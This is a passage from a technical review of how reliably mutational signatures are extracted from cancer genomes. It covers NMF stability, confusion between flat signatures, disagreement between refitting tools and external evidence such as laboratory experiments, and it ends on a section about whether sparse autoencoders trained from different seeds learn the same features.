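The reconstruction error was a better warning sign. With 5,000 mutations and 96 mutation types, the average count is 52, and chance variation alone would give the true signatures a mean squared error of at most about 52. The error with 200 tumours was more than twice that, so the factorisation was clearly missing something. But with 3,000 tumours the error was down to 41, and the program still had not recovered all the signatures. The error would also be harder to interpret in real tumours, whose counts vary more than this simulation allows.

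The simulation may exaggerate how many tumours are needed to recover the correct signatures. Pancotti and colleagues drew every exposure from a uniform distribution, so nearly every tumour contained some of every signature. Real tumours usually lack many signatures, and NMF relies on these absences to tell signatures apart. *A comprehensive comparison of tools for fitting mutational signatures* (Medo, Ng and Medová, 2024) reports between one and 11 signatures per tumour in the COSMIC data. Pancotti and colleagues acknowledge that their tumours may be unrealistic but say this does not affect their technical conclusions. Their conclusion about stability holds, because one clear case shows that a stable answer can be wrong, but the figure of 10,000 tumours is less certain. Their measure of success is also strict, because recovering ten of the 11 signatures counts as a failure.

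They also tried sets of less flat signatures in which each signature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one other. With 11 such signatures, the program succeeded on one of ten data sets at 500 tumours and nine of ten at 1,000, but the average stability hardly changed, from 0.82 to 0.83. With 20 signatures, the program failed on every data set of up to 5,000 tumours, which is more than the 2,780 genomes in PCAWG, and succeeded on one of ten at 10,000. The average stability stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 throughout.

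### A stable extraction with a poor fit

A similar mismatch appears in real data. In *Colibactin-associated mutations in the human colon*, Hiatt, Peterson and colleagues (2026) sequenced 125 crypts, the small pits that line the colon, from 21 men without colorectal cancer. They ran SigProfilerExtractor separately on clonal mutations, which most of a crypt's cells share, and subclonal mutations, which only some cells carry.

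For single-base changes, the subclonal extraction had an average stability of 0.99, and its least stable signature also scored 0.99. Yet the mutations reconstructed from these signatures had an average correlation of only 0.464 with the observed ones. The clonal extraction was slightly less stable, at 0.94, but its correlation was at least 0.9. The difference in stability was larger for small insertions and deletions, with an average of 0.97 for the subclonal extraction and 0.86 for the clonal one. The subclonal correlation was again lower, at 0.581 compared with at least 0.9.

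The subclonal signatures could still be correct despite the low correlations. Hiatt and colleagues used a finer classification with 288 types of single-base change, and there were fewer subclonal mutations. If a crypt has 100 mutations spread over 288 types, most counts will be zero or one, and even the true signatures would correlate poorly with those counts. The subclonal data also probably contain false C>A mutations caused by DNA damage in the laboratory. Any of these problems would be a reason to distrust the result, and none of them could be detected from the stability score. Hiatt and colleagues' main findings do not depend on the subclonal mutations.

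### Why flat signatures get confused

Researchers had long called some signatures flat without measuring it. Pancotti and colleagues define flatness as the cosine similarity between a signature and a uniform profile with 1/96 in every entry. Because a signature's entries sᵢ sum to 1, this simplifies to

flatness = 1 / √(96 Σ sᵢ²)

A perfectly even signature scores 1, and one with a single mutation type scores about 0.10. The COSMIC signatures range from 0.15 to 0.87. SBS3 is the flattest, and SBS40 and SBS5 also score near the top.

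Flat signatures resemble one another because they all resemble the uniform profile. If two signatures each have a flatness of 0.87 and deviate from uniformity in unrelated ways, their cosine similarity is 0.87², or about 0.76. SBS40 is even more similar to SBS3 (0.88) and SBS5 (0.83). Refitting can therefore move mutations from one flat signature to another without changing the reconstructed tumour much.

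Having few mutations makes this worse. In Medo and colleagues' simulations, 100 mutations were enough to show the four sharp peaks of SBS1. The same number from SBS5 gives only about one mutation per type, so chance variation hides its differences from SBS3 and SBS40. Across the catalogue, the flatter a signature was, the less accurately refitting tools measured it, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

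Confusing SBS3 with another flat signature can affect treatment. SBS3 is associated with tumours that cannot repair broken DNA by homologous recombination, often because they have lost the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. Drugs called PARP inhibitors are an option for such tumours, so finding SBS3 may suggest that a patient could benefit from one.

Researchers had reported SBS3 in a substantial share of multiple myelomas, a cancer of the bone marrow. *A practical guide for mutational signature analysis in hematological malignancies* (Maura, Degasperi and colleagues, 2019) tested this claim on 30 myelomas. De novo extraction did not find SBS3. Refitting the tumours with all 30 signatures then in COSMIC did find it, but also found signatures of tobacco smoke and liver cancer, which make little sense in myeloma.

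They then compared fits with and without SBS3. Removing it made the fit slightly worse, as removing any signature tends to do, and most of its mutations were reassigned to SBS5 and SBS8, which are also flat. Replacing either SBS5 or SBS8 with SBS3 made the fit much worse, so SBS5 and SBS8 were needed to explain the data but SBS3 was not. HRDetect, a classifier that also uses other kinds of DNA damage, classified none of the tumours as repair-deficient when SBS3 was left out. With SBS3 included, it flagged one, which Maura and colleagues consider a false positive because the tumour lacked the other damage typical of repair deficiency.

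The problem also occurs outside myeloma. *Benchmarking 13 tools for mutational signature attribution* (Jiang, Wu and Rozen, 2025) cites a study that reported SBS3 in nearly half of lung tumours from people who had never smoked, although HRDetect found the repair defect in only 16% of them.

SBS40 may be even more widely misassigned. The PCAWG researchers found it in nearly every type of cancer, whereas Jin and colleagues, reanalysing the same tumours with MuSiCal, found it only in kidney and bladder cancers. Their evidence includes its correlation with ID5, a signature of small deletions that tends to occur with SBS40. If SBS40 were present in almost every type of cancer, the two signatures should be correlated in most of them, but even with the PCAWG assignments, the correlation was strong only in kidney and bladder cancers. Assigning too many mutations to SBS40 also leaves too few for other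 signatures.

### Is the catalogue redundant?

Pancotti and colleagues suspect that COSMIC contains signatures that do not correspond to separate processes. They removed 19 of its 79 single-base signatures as sequencing artefacts and asked how compactly they could represent the other 60. Their method, archetypal analysis, looks for a small set of extreme profiles, called archetypes. It approximates each signature sᵢ as a weighted average of archetypes zₖ by minimising

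Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − Σₖ αᵢₖzₖ‖²

where the weights αᵢₖ are non-negative and sum to 1 for each signature. Each archetype must itself be a weighted average of the original signatures, so the method cannot invent a profile more extreme than any in the catalogue.

Twenty-nine archetypes explained 95% of the variance and reconstructed all 60 signatures with cosine similarities above 0.8. Most archetypes were nearly identical to an existing signature. Most of the flat signatures shared one archetype, which was the main contributor to SBS3, SBS5, SBS40 and six others.

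Pancotti and colleagues argue that the overlap between signatures and the lack of a known cause for many of them suggest that some are products of over-fitting. Alternatively, different processes may leave similar marks. The signatures would then be real but hard to separate, and merging them would lose information.

A cosine of 0.8 is a weak standard for redundancy, because even SBS3 and a uniform profile, which contains no information about any mutational process, have a cosine of 0.87. When Pancotti and colleagues refitted simulated tumours with the archetypes instead of the true signatures, the average cosine fell only from 0.967 to 0.958, but the mean absolute error rose by about 60%. Some archetypes also group signatures with different, experimentally established causes. For example, SBS7b, caused by ultraviolet light, and SBS30, caused by a defect in DNA repair, share a main archetype.

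Later work on kidney cancer showed that one of the suspect signatures, SBS40, was too broad. Senkin, Moody and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic variation of mutagenic exposures in kidney cancer genomes*, extracted signatures from 962 clear cell kidney cancers from 11 countries. Three of the signatures had no good match in COSMIC, but their combination had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to SBS40. They concluded that the large number of tumours had allowed them to separate SBS40 into three parts, which they named SBS40a, SBS40b and SBS40c.

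They found the same three signatures when they repeated the extraction with different settings and subsets of the tumours. The differences between the signatures are better evidence, though. SBS40a occurs in many types of cancer, while SBS40b and SBS40c are largely restricted to the kidney. Countries with more kidney cancer also had more SBS40b mutations per tumour, and patients with more of these mutations tended to have poorer kidney function. The case for SBS40c is weaker, since it accounts for only about 3% of mutations.

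So at least part of SBS40 is probably real rather than an artefact, but the old SBS40 did not represent a single process. Researchers divided it when they had more data, although the archetypes were a reason to combine it with other flat signatures.

The split does not settle where SBS40 occurs. *Ancestry and somatic profile indicate acral melanoma origin and prognosis* (2026) attributes about 53% of the mutations in 116 samples of acral melanoma, a skin cancer of the hands and feet, to SBS40a. It reports only two other single-base signatures, SBS1 and SBS5, so the result depends on separating SBS40a from SBS5. Both are flat, and refitting is least reliable at separating flat signatures.

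SBS5 could also be a mixture, as Jin and colleagues suspect, but it fits some normal tissues well. According to *Collateral mutagenesis funnels multiple sources of DNA damage* (2025), it accounts for 62% to 86% of mutations in neurons, other brain cells called glia, and the cells that produce eggs and sperm. After subtracting the other signatures, the researchers found that the remaining mutations resembled SBS5 more than any other flat signature or a uniform profile. They argue that SBS5 behaves as one process, even though several kinds of DNA damage may contribute to it.

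Researchers can also miss a real process by assuming that any signature they can reconstruct from known ones is not new. In *Identification and validation of a previously missed mutational signature in colorectal cancer*, Kazachkova, Otlu and colleagues (2026) revisited SBS_D, a signature they had extracted from 802 colorectal cancers. They had originally explained it as a mixture of four COSMIC signatures, including SBS18, because the mixture reached the usual cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.90. But the same extraction had returned another signature that matched SBS18 almost perfectly, and SBS_D mutations tended to arise later in a tumour's development.

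They then found SBS_D in three other collections, with 2,616 tumours in total. COSMIC has provisionally named it SBS111. When they allowed every COSMIC signature in the mixture, the cosine rose to 0.98, but the new mixture was less plausible because it relied on signatures of DNA repair defects that these tumours did not appear to have.

Other researchers may have missed SBS_D because they analysed all their tumours together. Adding tumours helps only if it makes the signatures easier to separate. When Kazachkova and colleagues added repair-deficient tumours to their own data, for a total of 981, none of the 27 extracted signatures had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with SBS_D.

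### Simulating from the final answer

Jin and colleagues' MuSiCal includes a check that looks for mistakes after extraction, when researchers match the new signatures to a catalogue and estimate their exposures:

1. Take the final catalogue signatures and exposures, and simulate a new mutation table from them.
2. Run de novo extraction on the simulated table with the same settings and rank as for the real data.
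3. Compare the signatures extracted from the simulated table with those extracted from the real one.

If the final result describes the tumours well, the two extractions should return similar signatures. Jin and colleagues compare the signatures instead of the two tables because differences between the tables mainly reflect reconstruction error, while the signatures capture how mutation types vary together across tumours.

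Jin and colleagues demonstrated the check on PCAWG's glioblastomas, a type of brain tumour. MuSiCal assigned eight COSMIC signatures to the tumours, including SBS8 but not SBS40, whereas the PCAWG researchers had assigned four, including SBS40 but not SBS8. When Jin and colleagues simulated tumours from the PCAWG assignments, the extracted signatures contained a large SBS40 component that was missing from the real data, and lacked SBS8, for which the real data gave strong evidence. The simulation based on MuSiCal's assignments matched the real data much better.

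Across other cancers, the check again indicated that PCAWG had assigned too much SBS40. It also revealed the apparent excess of SBS5 in MuSiCal's own results. However, the comparison somewhat favours MuSiCal, which uses the same check to set its matching and refitting thresholds, whereas PCAWG's assignments were not tuned this way. MuSiCal tries a grid of threshold values, finds those that bring the two sets of signatures closest, and among those keeps the ones that assign the fewest signatures.

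The check can't detect every wrong answer. In the two-signature example, minimum-volume NMF could return the tight pair from both the real data and the simulation, and the pair would pass. Merged components can also pass, because data simulated from a merged signature contain nothing that would separate its parts.

Researchers who suspect that a component is a merger can run a simulation like Pancotti and colleagues'. They can simulate tumours with the separate signatures, using the number of tumours and mutations in their own study, and check whether the program recovers those signatures. If it doesn't, finding one component in the real data is little evidence that only one process is present. The result depends on the simulated exposures, which should be as realistic as possible.

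### Disagreement between refitting tools

Refitting to a fixed catalogue avoids having to discover signatures, but the exposures still depend on the software. In *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting*, Sliacky and Kovacova (2026) ran five tools on 427 tumour exomes from 100 patients and on one whole genome. Musicatk and Sigminer gave nearly identical results, with correlations above 0.999. MutationalPatterns was fairly close to both, and SigProfilerAssignment was somewhat less close. Sigfit's results had cosine similarities below 0.25 to those of every other tool. The other four tools ranked SBS5 among the main signatures, but sigfit ranked SBS25 first. SBS25 is about as flat as SBS5 by Pancotti and colleagues' measure.

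This comparison is weak evidence of how the tools perform on tumours. The exomes had a median of 815,684 mutations after filtering, far more than a tumour normally acquires in the protein-coding part of its genome, so most were probably inherited variants. The tools also did not all use the same built-in catalogue, which could explain some of the disagreement. Sliacky and Kovacova rescaled the results before comparing them, did not repeat the runs, and had no true exposures to check the results against. They note that sigfit's different results do not show that it is less accurate.

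Medo and colleagues ran a stronger test, with 12 tools and simulated tumours modelled on eight types of cancer. None of the tools was their own. With 100 mutations per tumour, SigProfilerSingleSample was the most accurate. SigProfilerAssignment was best with 2,000, and it and MuSiCal were clearly ahead with 50,000. The tools disagreed most about flat signatures and often assigned them too few mutations. (Developers' own tests are less consistent. *Assigning mutational signatures to individual samples and individual somatic mutations with SigProfilerAssignment* ranks that tool first, while Jiang and colleagues rank their own tool, PASA, first for single-base mutations, with MuSiCal close behind.)

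Jiang and colleagues think part of the disagreement is unavoidable. They found that dozens of combinations of signatures can often reconstruct the same tumour reasonably well, even when the method favours small combinations. A close match to the observed mutations therefore does not identify the right combination. Medo and colleagues found that the reconstruction scores of two leading tools depended heavily on the number of mutations and were poor guides to whether the exposures were accurate.

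The best tools agreed closely on simulated tumours with 50,000 mutations, but often disagreed widely on 146 real tumours with more than 50,000. Medo and colleagues reproduced this disagreement by simulating tumours with signatures missing from the catalogue. When such signatures caused 20% to 40% of the mutations, the tools reassigned most of those mutations to catalogue signatures in different ways. Unknown signatures are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the disagreement on real tumours, and having more mutations per tumour would not solve this problem.

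It also complicates the choice of catalogue. Maura and colleagues got more sensible results in myeloma by refitting only with signatures they had already extracted from the same tumours. Medo and colleagues found that shortening the catalogue helped when tumours had about 100 mutations, but that a good tool with the full catalogue did better when they had 2,000 or more. The two results are compatible, because Maura and colleagues used older tools that are prone to adding unnecessary signatures. A short catalogue protects against a false SBS3, but if it omits the signature of an active process, the tool will assign that process's mutations to the remaining signatures.

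## Evidence for a signature from outside the factorisation

A stable signature that fits the data well can still be wrong, so researchers look for evidence that the factorisation did not use. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

1. A different algorithm finds the signature in the same tumours. It is then less likely to be a quirk of one program, but errors in the mutation table affect both programs.
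2. The signature appears in other patients. Chance variation in one group of tumours can't explain this, although two studies can make the same mistake.
3. Its mutations share a property that the fit ignored, such as when they arose or where they lie in the genome.
4. People with a known exposure have more of it.
5. The exposure, or the loss of a repair gene, produces it in laboratory cells, while control cells lack it.

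The order isn't strict. Finding a signature in thousands of new patients can be better evidence than a weak association with smoking.

### A second algorithm on the same tumours

Díaz-Gay, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer*, sequenced 981 tumours from 11 countries. Their main analysis covered the 802 tumours that had working DNA repair and came from patients who had not had chemotherapy. They extracted signatures with SigProfilerExtractor and checked them with mSigHdp, which uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process instead of NMF.

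SigProfilerExtractor found 16 single-base signatures and mSigHdp found 17. Fifteen of mSigHdp's signatures had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with one of SigProfilerExtractor's. One of the remaining two was an extra signature of the APOBEC enzymes, which can mutate a cell's own DNA. The other was a mixture of two signatures that mSigHdp had also returned separately, so it was probably due to over-fitting. Four of SigProfilerExtractor's signatures had no accepted explanation in terms of COSMIC signatures, and mSigHdp reproduced all four with cosine similarities above 0.95.

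The second algorithm was a useful addition because the repeated NMF runs were a weak test of uniqueness. Díaz-Gay and colleagues ran NMF 500 times at each rank, but they computed the starting values from the data instead of drawing them at random.

The two programs agreed less about small insertions and deletions. SigProfilerExtractor found ten signatures and mSigHdp eight, of which six matched directly. Their versions of a new signature, ID_J, had a cosine similarity of only 0.64. Díaz-Gay and colleagues attribute this to contamination of SigProfilerExtractor's version by another signature, ID1. That is plausible, but the geographic evidence for ID_J is stronger. The odds of finding it in a tumour were 9.6 times as high in Argentina as in the other countries. It also tended to occur in the same tumours as SBS89 and DBS8, a signature of double-base changes. SigProfilerExtractor did not use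 the patients' countries to define ID_J's pattern, although mSigHdp used them to group the tumours.

### Four signatures from one study

Islam and colleagues ran SigProfilerExtractor on 4,643 cancer genomes and 19,184 exomes and reported four new signatures. The evidence now varies widely among the four.

| Signature | First reported by Islam and colleagues in | Also reported in | Other evidence |
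|---|---|---|---|
| SBS92 | Bladder cancers | Normal bladder tissue | More common in smokers |
| SBS93 | Stomach cancers | Oesophageal and colorectal cancers | Similar strand asymmetry in stomach and oesophageal cancers |
| SBS94 | Nine colorectal cancers | A later set of colorectal cancers | 98% of its mutations looked real; more common in Colombia |
| SBS95 | Liver cancers from one project | No other cohort | None |

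SBS92 has the strongest support. Bladder cancers from people who had ever smoked had nine times as many SBS92 mutations as those from people who had never smoked. Islam and colleagues then analysed 88 small samples of normal bladder lining and extracted a signature with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to SBS92. Levels of this signature were three times as high in smokers.

The signatures from the tumours and the normal tissue also had the same strand asymmetry. When a cell reads a gene to make RNA, it repairs damage more thoroughly on the strand it is reading than on the other. A chemical that damages the base A therefore leaves more mutations where the A is on the strand that the cell does not read. The usual 96 mutation types do not distinguish the two strands, so the matching asymmetry adds to the evidence from the cosine similarity. In SBS92, the asymmetry suggests that something damages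 A and G, as many chemicals in tobacco smoke do.

COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2025) credits the first identification of SBS92 to a 2020 study of normal bladder tissue by Lawson and colleagues. According to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *DNA changes in healthy bladder provide clues on how cancer arises*, the researchers took 2,097 biopsies and found a new signature associated with smoking. The 88 samples that Islam and colleagues analysed came from that study, so their analysis checked an earlier discovery without adding a cohort.

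The association between SBS92 and smoking does not identify the chemical responsible. COSMIC describes the support for it as statistical. Smoking can also affect more than one signature in the same tissue. *Somatic ERCC2 mutations are associated with a distinct genomic signature* reports another smoking-associated signature, with a broad range of base changes, in bladder and related cancers. In a laboratory experiment, bladder cells exposed to benzo[a]pyrene, a carcinogen in tobacco smoke, acquired a C>A pattern similar to SBS4. SBS92 consists mainly of T>C changes, so a different chemical may cause it.

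A failed replication can also be misleading. Islam and colleagues could not find SBS92 in a large set of bladder cancer exomes, where they expected most tumours to have fewer than 15 SBS92 mutations. To test whether this was too few to detect, they took the genomes in which they had found SBS92 and kept only the parts that exome sequencing would cover. They could no longer find the signature in those genomes either, so its absence from the exomes was not evidence against it.

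The case for SBS93 initially looked weaker. Islam and colleagues found a similar signature in 552 oesophageal cancers, but its cosine similarity to SBS93 was only 0.88, and in their own simulations they counted anything below 0.90 as a false signature. They calculated that two random vectors would match this closely about one time in a million, but real signatures aren't random, and SBS3 and SBS40, which COSMIC lists separately, also have a cosine similarity of 0.88. However, the strand asymmetry matched too, and Díaz-Gay and colleagues later identified SBS93 in colorectal cancers with both of their algorithms, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

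SBS94 was prominent in one colorectal cancer and contributed less to eight others. Islam and colleagues inspected its mutations in the sequencing data and judged 98% of them likely to be real. The signature is therefore unlikely to come from sequencing errors, but it could still combine several mutational processes that the factorisation has merged.

COSMIC's *SBS94* (2026) still lists the signature as not replicated in additional studies. However, Díaz-Gay and colleagues reported it in their colorectal cancers, and the odds of a tumour having it were almost 20 times as high in Colombia as elsewhere. Tumours with SBS94 also tended to have DBS6, which they extracted from a separate table of double-base changes. The catalogue they used to interpret their signatures already contained SBS94, so the finding was not fully independent of earlier work. But the pattern is hard to explain as noise,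 and it suggests why SBS94 was rare in earlier studies, which mostly sequenced patients from North America and Europe.

Islam and colleagues found SBS95 only in a set of 109 liver cancers. It was the main signature in five samples from one project and made a modest contribution to 24 others. They classified it as a possible artefact because they found no association or external replication. This is a sensible default, but an exposure confined to one region could produce the same result. Resequencing the tumours at another centre would test this better than waiting for the signature to appear elsewhere.

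### Components that recur across expression data sets

Factorisation methods also differ in how often their components recur in new patients. In *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes*, Cantini, Kairov and colleagues (2019) tested this with gene expression from 14 colorectal, eight breast and four ovarian cancer data sets. They compared NMF with principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA), which makes its components as statistically independent as possible and allows negative entries. One version, stabilised ICA, repeats the analysis and prioritises components that recur between runs.

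They applied each method separately to every data set and then looked for reciprocal best hits. Two components from different data sets count as a match if each correlates more strongly with the other than with anything else in the other's data set. A component that recurred in all 14 colorectal data sets would ideally have 13 matches.

In the colorectal data, stabilised ICA left 65 components unmatched, compared with 129 for NMF and 173 for principal component analysis. Stabilised ICA produced 2,900 matches, about 1,000 more than the other methods. Choosing NMF's rank with the cophenetic coefficient still left 12% of its components unmatched, compared with 6.7% for stabilised ICA.

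NMF's components were also harder to interpret. They largely reflected each gene's average expression until Cantini and colleagues corrected for it, and none significantly predicted the patient's sex. In one large colorectal data set, several NMF components predicted tumour growth about equally well, while stabilised ICA had one component clearly associated with growth.

The number of matches overstates how well components recur, because the most similar pair between two data sets always counts as a match, even if the correlation is weak. In the ovarian data, the average correlation between stabilised ICA's matches was only 0.396, even though all four data sets came from the same 418 tumours, measured with different technologies.

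The design of the comparison also somewhat favours ICA, because Cantini and colleagues used a stabilised version of ICA that they had developed but ran NMF without an equivalent step. They knew of no validated tool for stabilising NMF in gene expression. But ordinary ICA also produced tighter groups of matching components than NMF did, so stabilisation does not explain the whole difference. The result may not apply to mutation counts, where they acknowledge that NMF has performed well.

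Even a component that recurs in many cohorts may have a technical cause. One group of matching ICA components reflected the proportion of G and C bases in the genes, which Cantini and colleagues classify as a technical factor. Laboratories that use similar equipment can have the same biases, so evidence from new patients is stronger when the sequencing and data processing also differ.

### A colorectal signature that earlier studies missed

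Relying on earlier cohorts can also lead researchers to reject a real signature. Díaz-Gay and colleagues found SBS_D, now provisionally named SBS111, in 428 of their 802 colorectal cancers. They explained it as a mixture of COSMIC signatures, although it accounted for 8.5% of all the mutations, a larger share than 12 of the other 15 signatures.

Their software could also explain a similar signature, SBS_F, as a mixture, but they rejected that explanation, partly because researchers had already extracted SBS_F from another cohort. No one had previously reported SBS_D, so they accepted the mixture explanation for it and did not count it as a new signature.

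The earlier studies were not a fair test for SBS_D, because they included repair-deficient tumours. These tumours have about 100,000 single-base mutations each, roughly ten times as many as the others, and some of their signatures resemble SBS_D. SBS_D usually accounts for only 5% to 20% of the mutations in the tumours that have it, so the factorisation can miss it while fitting the much larger signatures. Several studies missed SBS_D, but probably all for this reason.

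In a June 2025 preprint, Kazachkova and colleagues reported finding SBS_D in three other collections of tumours. They filtered the collections to resemble the original 802 tumours, which left 390 mostly American, 694 Swedish and 1,532 British tumours. They then extracted signatures from each collection separately. In their final paper, published in August 2026, they added a check with two other programs, MuSiCal and SignatureToolsLib, and both found SBS_D in the original tumours.

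Kazachkova and colleagues compared SBS_D with SBS18, the main non-clock-like part of the proposed mixture, using properties that were not used in the factorisation. They did this because a mixture can recur as reliably as a single process, so replication alone could not show that SBS_D was distinct.

One piece of evidence was the timing of mutations. When a tumour duplicates part of a chromosome, it also copies the mutations already there, so a mutation on both copies arose before the duplication. A mutation on only one copy probably arose afterwards. Among tumours in which SBS_D was active only before or only after the duplication, it was more often active after. SBS18 was rarely active only after the duplication.

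The other was the position of the mutations relative to nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around. SBS18 mutations were more common near nucleosomes, and their frequency rose and fell at regular intervals along the DNA. SBS_D mutations were less common near nucleosomes and showed no regular pattern of this kind. The nucleosome positions came from a leukaemia cell line, so they may not match those in the colon exactly, but SBS18 and SBS_D mutations were still distributed differently on the same map.

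Other properties did not separate SBS_D from SBS18. The two signatures had similar strand asymmetries and similar distributions between parts of the genome that cells copy early and late. Strand asymmetry would have been weaker evidence anyway, because the original extraction used 288 mutation types, which already record whether a mutation lies in a gene and on which strand.

The cause of SBS_D is still uncertain. When Kazachkova and colleagues allowed all COSMIC signatures in the reconstruction, SBS10c contributed the most. SBS10c occurs in tumours with certain mutations in POLD1, a gene involved in copying DNA. The tumours with SBS_D had neither these mutations nor the 10- to 100-fold increase in mutations that usually comes with a POLD1 or mismatch-repair defect. They did have about 1.3 times as many small insertions and deletions as tumours without SBS_D, and the other three cohorts showed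 a similar increase.

Kazachkova and colleagues suggest that DNA copying and repair become slightly less accurate late in a tumour's development. They say that testing this requires laboratory experiments, and that SBS_D might split into several signatures with more data.

### Producing signatures in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can expose cells to one known chemical, grow a colony from a single survivor and sequence it. Every cell in the colony inherits the survivor's mutations, which makes them easy to detect. Untreated colonies show which mutations would have arisen anyway.

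Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, tested 79 known or suspected carcinogens on human stem cells and sequenced 324 genomes. Forty-one produced a characteristic signature of single-base changes, and some of these signatures resembled those from tumours. The other 38 may still cause mutations at different doses or in other tissues.

The same approach works for faulty DNA repair. In *A systematic CRISPR screen defines mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures*, Zou, Koh and colleagues (2021) disabled 43 genes in human stem cells, grew the cells without adding any mutagen, and sequenced 173 colonies. Losing any one of nine genes produced a clear signature. Losing some of the other 34 might produce one only when cells are exposed to a mutagen, which this experiment did not test.

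Experimental and patient data link a mutational signature to colibactin, a DNA-damaging substance made by some gut bacteria. Pleguezuelos-Manzano, Puschhof and colleagues (2020), in *Mutational signature in colorectal cancer caused by genotoxic pks+ E. coli*, repeatedly injected colibactin-producing bacteria into miniature human intestines, called organoids, over five months. They injected other organoids with the same strain with its colibactin genes disabled. Only the organoids given colibactin-producing bacteria acquired the signature, so colibactin caused it rather than the bacteria in general. The researchers then searched 5,876 cancer genomes from two cohorts and found the signature in some of them, mostly colorectal cancers.

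COSMIC lists the colibactin signatures as SBS88 for single-base changes and ID18 for insertions and deletions. Díaz-Gay and colleagues found at least one of them in 169 of 802 tumours. The signatures were 3.3 times as common in patients diagnosed before the age of 40 as in those over 70.

An association study of the bacteria alone would have missed this link. DNA from colibactin-producing bacteria was present in 12% of the tested tumours with the signatures and 13% of those without. Díaz-Gay and colleagues think the bacteria probably caused the mutations early in life and often disappeared in the decades before diagnosis. The laboratory experiment is especially valuable here because current exposure is a poor guide to past exposure.

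An experiment shows that a process can cause a signature, but it doesn't prove that it did so in a given tumour. Another process might leave a similar pattern, particularly if the signature is flat. The case for colibactin is strong because the bacteria that produce it live in the colon and the signature occurs mostly in colorectal cancers.

### COSMIC's standards of evidence

COSMIC records evidence for its signatures, including whether researchers found each one with different variant callers (the programs that identify mutations in sequencing data), at multiple sequencing centres and in additional studies. It also records whether another technique confirmed the mutations and whether an experiment reproduced the signature.

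These records help explain why COSMIC treats SBS94 and SBS95 differently, even though it lists both as unreplicated but confirmed by another technique. Researchers found SBS94 with different variant callers and at multiple centres. COSMIC's *SBS95* (2025) lists neither finding for SBS95 and calls it a possible sequencing artefact.

COSMIC's *SBS111* (2026) lists SBS_D as "not replicated", although Kazachkova and colleagues found it in four cohorts. COSMIC apparently chose this status because those findings came from the study that proposed the signature; it does not mean that a replication failed. Treating these findings differently from independent replication is reasonable, since one team's choices affect all of its analyses, but the status understates how much evidence there is.

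A signature can enter the catalogue before anyone knows its cause. SBS30 did, and researchers later showed by experiment that it results from the loss of NTHL1, a DNA repair gene.

Many signatures still have no known cause. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026), which introduces the current version, 3.6, does not give the total. Díaz-Gay and colleagues found 15 COSMIC signatures in the colorectal cancers they studied, and eight of these, including SBS93 and SBS94, had no known cause.

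### Is matching to the catalogue circular?

Researchers often support a new extraction by showing that its signatures match COSMIC. But according to COSMIC's *Human Cancer Signatures*, nearly all of its single-base reference signatures came from SigProfiler, the family of NMF programs that includes SigProfilerExtractor. If NMF distorts a flat signature the same way each time, the new version will match the old one and both will be wrong. The match is even weaker evidence if the new study includes the PCAWG tumours from which COSMIC's signatures mostly came.

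The match still has some value when the patients are different, because noise in the original tumours would not recur in new ones. COSMIC also assessed its signatures on another 1,865 genomes and 19,184 exomes. Finding a signature with mSigHdp only partly reduces the dependence on NMF, because mSigHdp also assumes that a tumour's mutations are a mixture of fixed signatures.

Laboratory signatures provide better evidence. When researchers expose cells to a single mutagen, they can obtain its signature by subtracting the mutations found in untreated cells, so they don't need NMF to separate it from other exposures. A catalogue signature that matches an experimental one has support from outside the factorisation. COSMIC now has a separate collection of experimental signatures, which makes these comparisons easier, but it can't provide a match for a signature whose cause nobody has tested.

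Researchers can also use new data to correct the catalogue. Díaz-Gay and colleagues found that SBS41 could be explained as a mixture of four signatures, including SBS93 (63%), which was unknown when SBS41 was first reported, and a new signature, SBS_O (19%). They regard SBS_O as a cleaner version of SBS41, but the mixture's cosine similarity to SBS41 was only 0.91, barely higher than the 0.90 that had led them to dismiss SBS_D.

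## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features from different seeds?

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights usually share some but not all of their features. Researchers measure this by training several SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed, the number that determines the starting weights. This is like restarting NMF on one fixed table, so it shows how much the features depend on the starting weights but not how much they depend on the choice of text.

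### Matching latents between runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents from different runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which SigProfilerExtractor also uses for signatures. They ran the matching once on the encoder vectors, which determine when each latent is active, and once on the decoder vectors, which give its direction. Two latents counted as a shared feature only if both matchings paired them and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance but allows an angle of about 46 degrees between the two vectors, so a shared feature's direction can differ noticeably between runs.

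By this definition, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Most pairs of latents were either clearly similar or nearly unrelated. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gave 53% for what appears to be the same setup, so a difference of ten points between studies may not mean much. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. The larger number of latents probably explains part of the drop.

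Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would be unmatched after eight. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others. The unmatched share fell more and more slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

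Many of the unmatched latents still looked meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. The same model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new examples would activate the latent. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that recurred in more SAEs tended to score higher, but some that appeared in only one also scored well. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its explanation scored 0.865, yet its assigned partner in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find interpretable. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for the contrast between the two runs, so it does not show how common such cases are.

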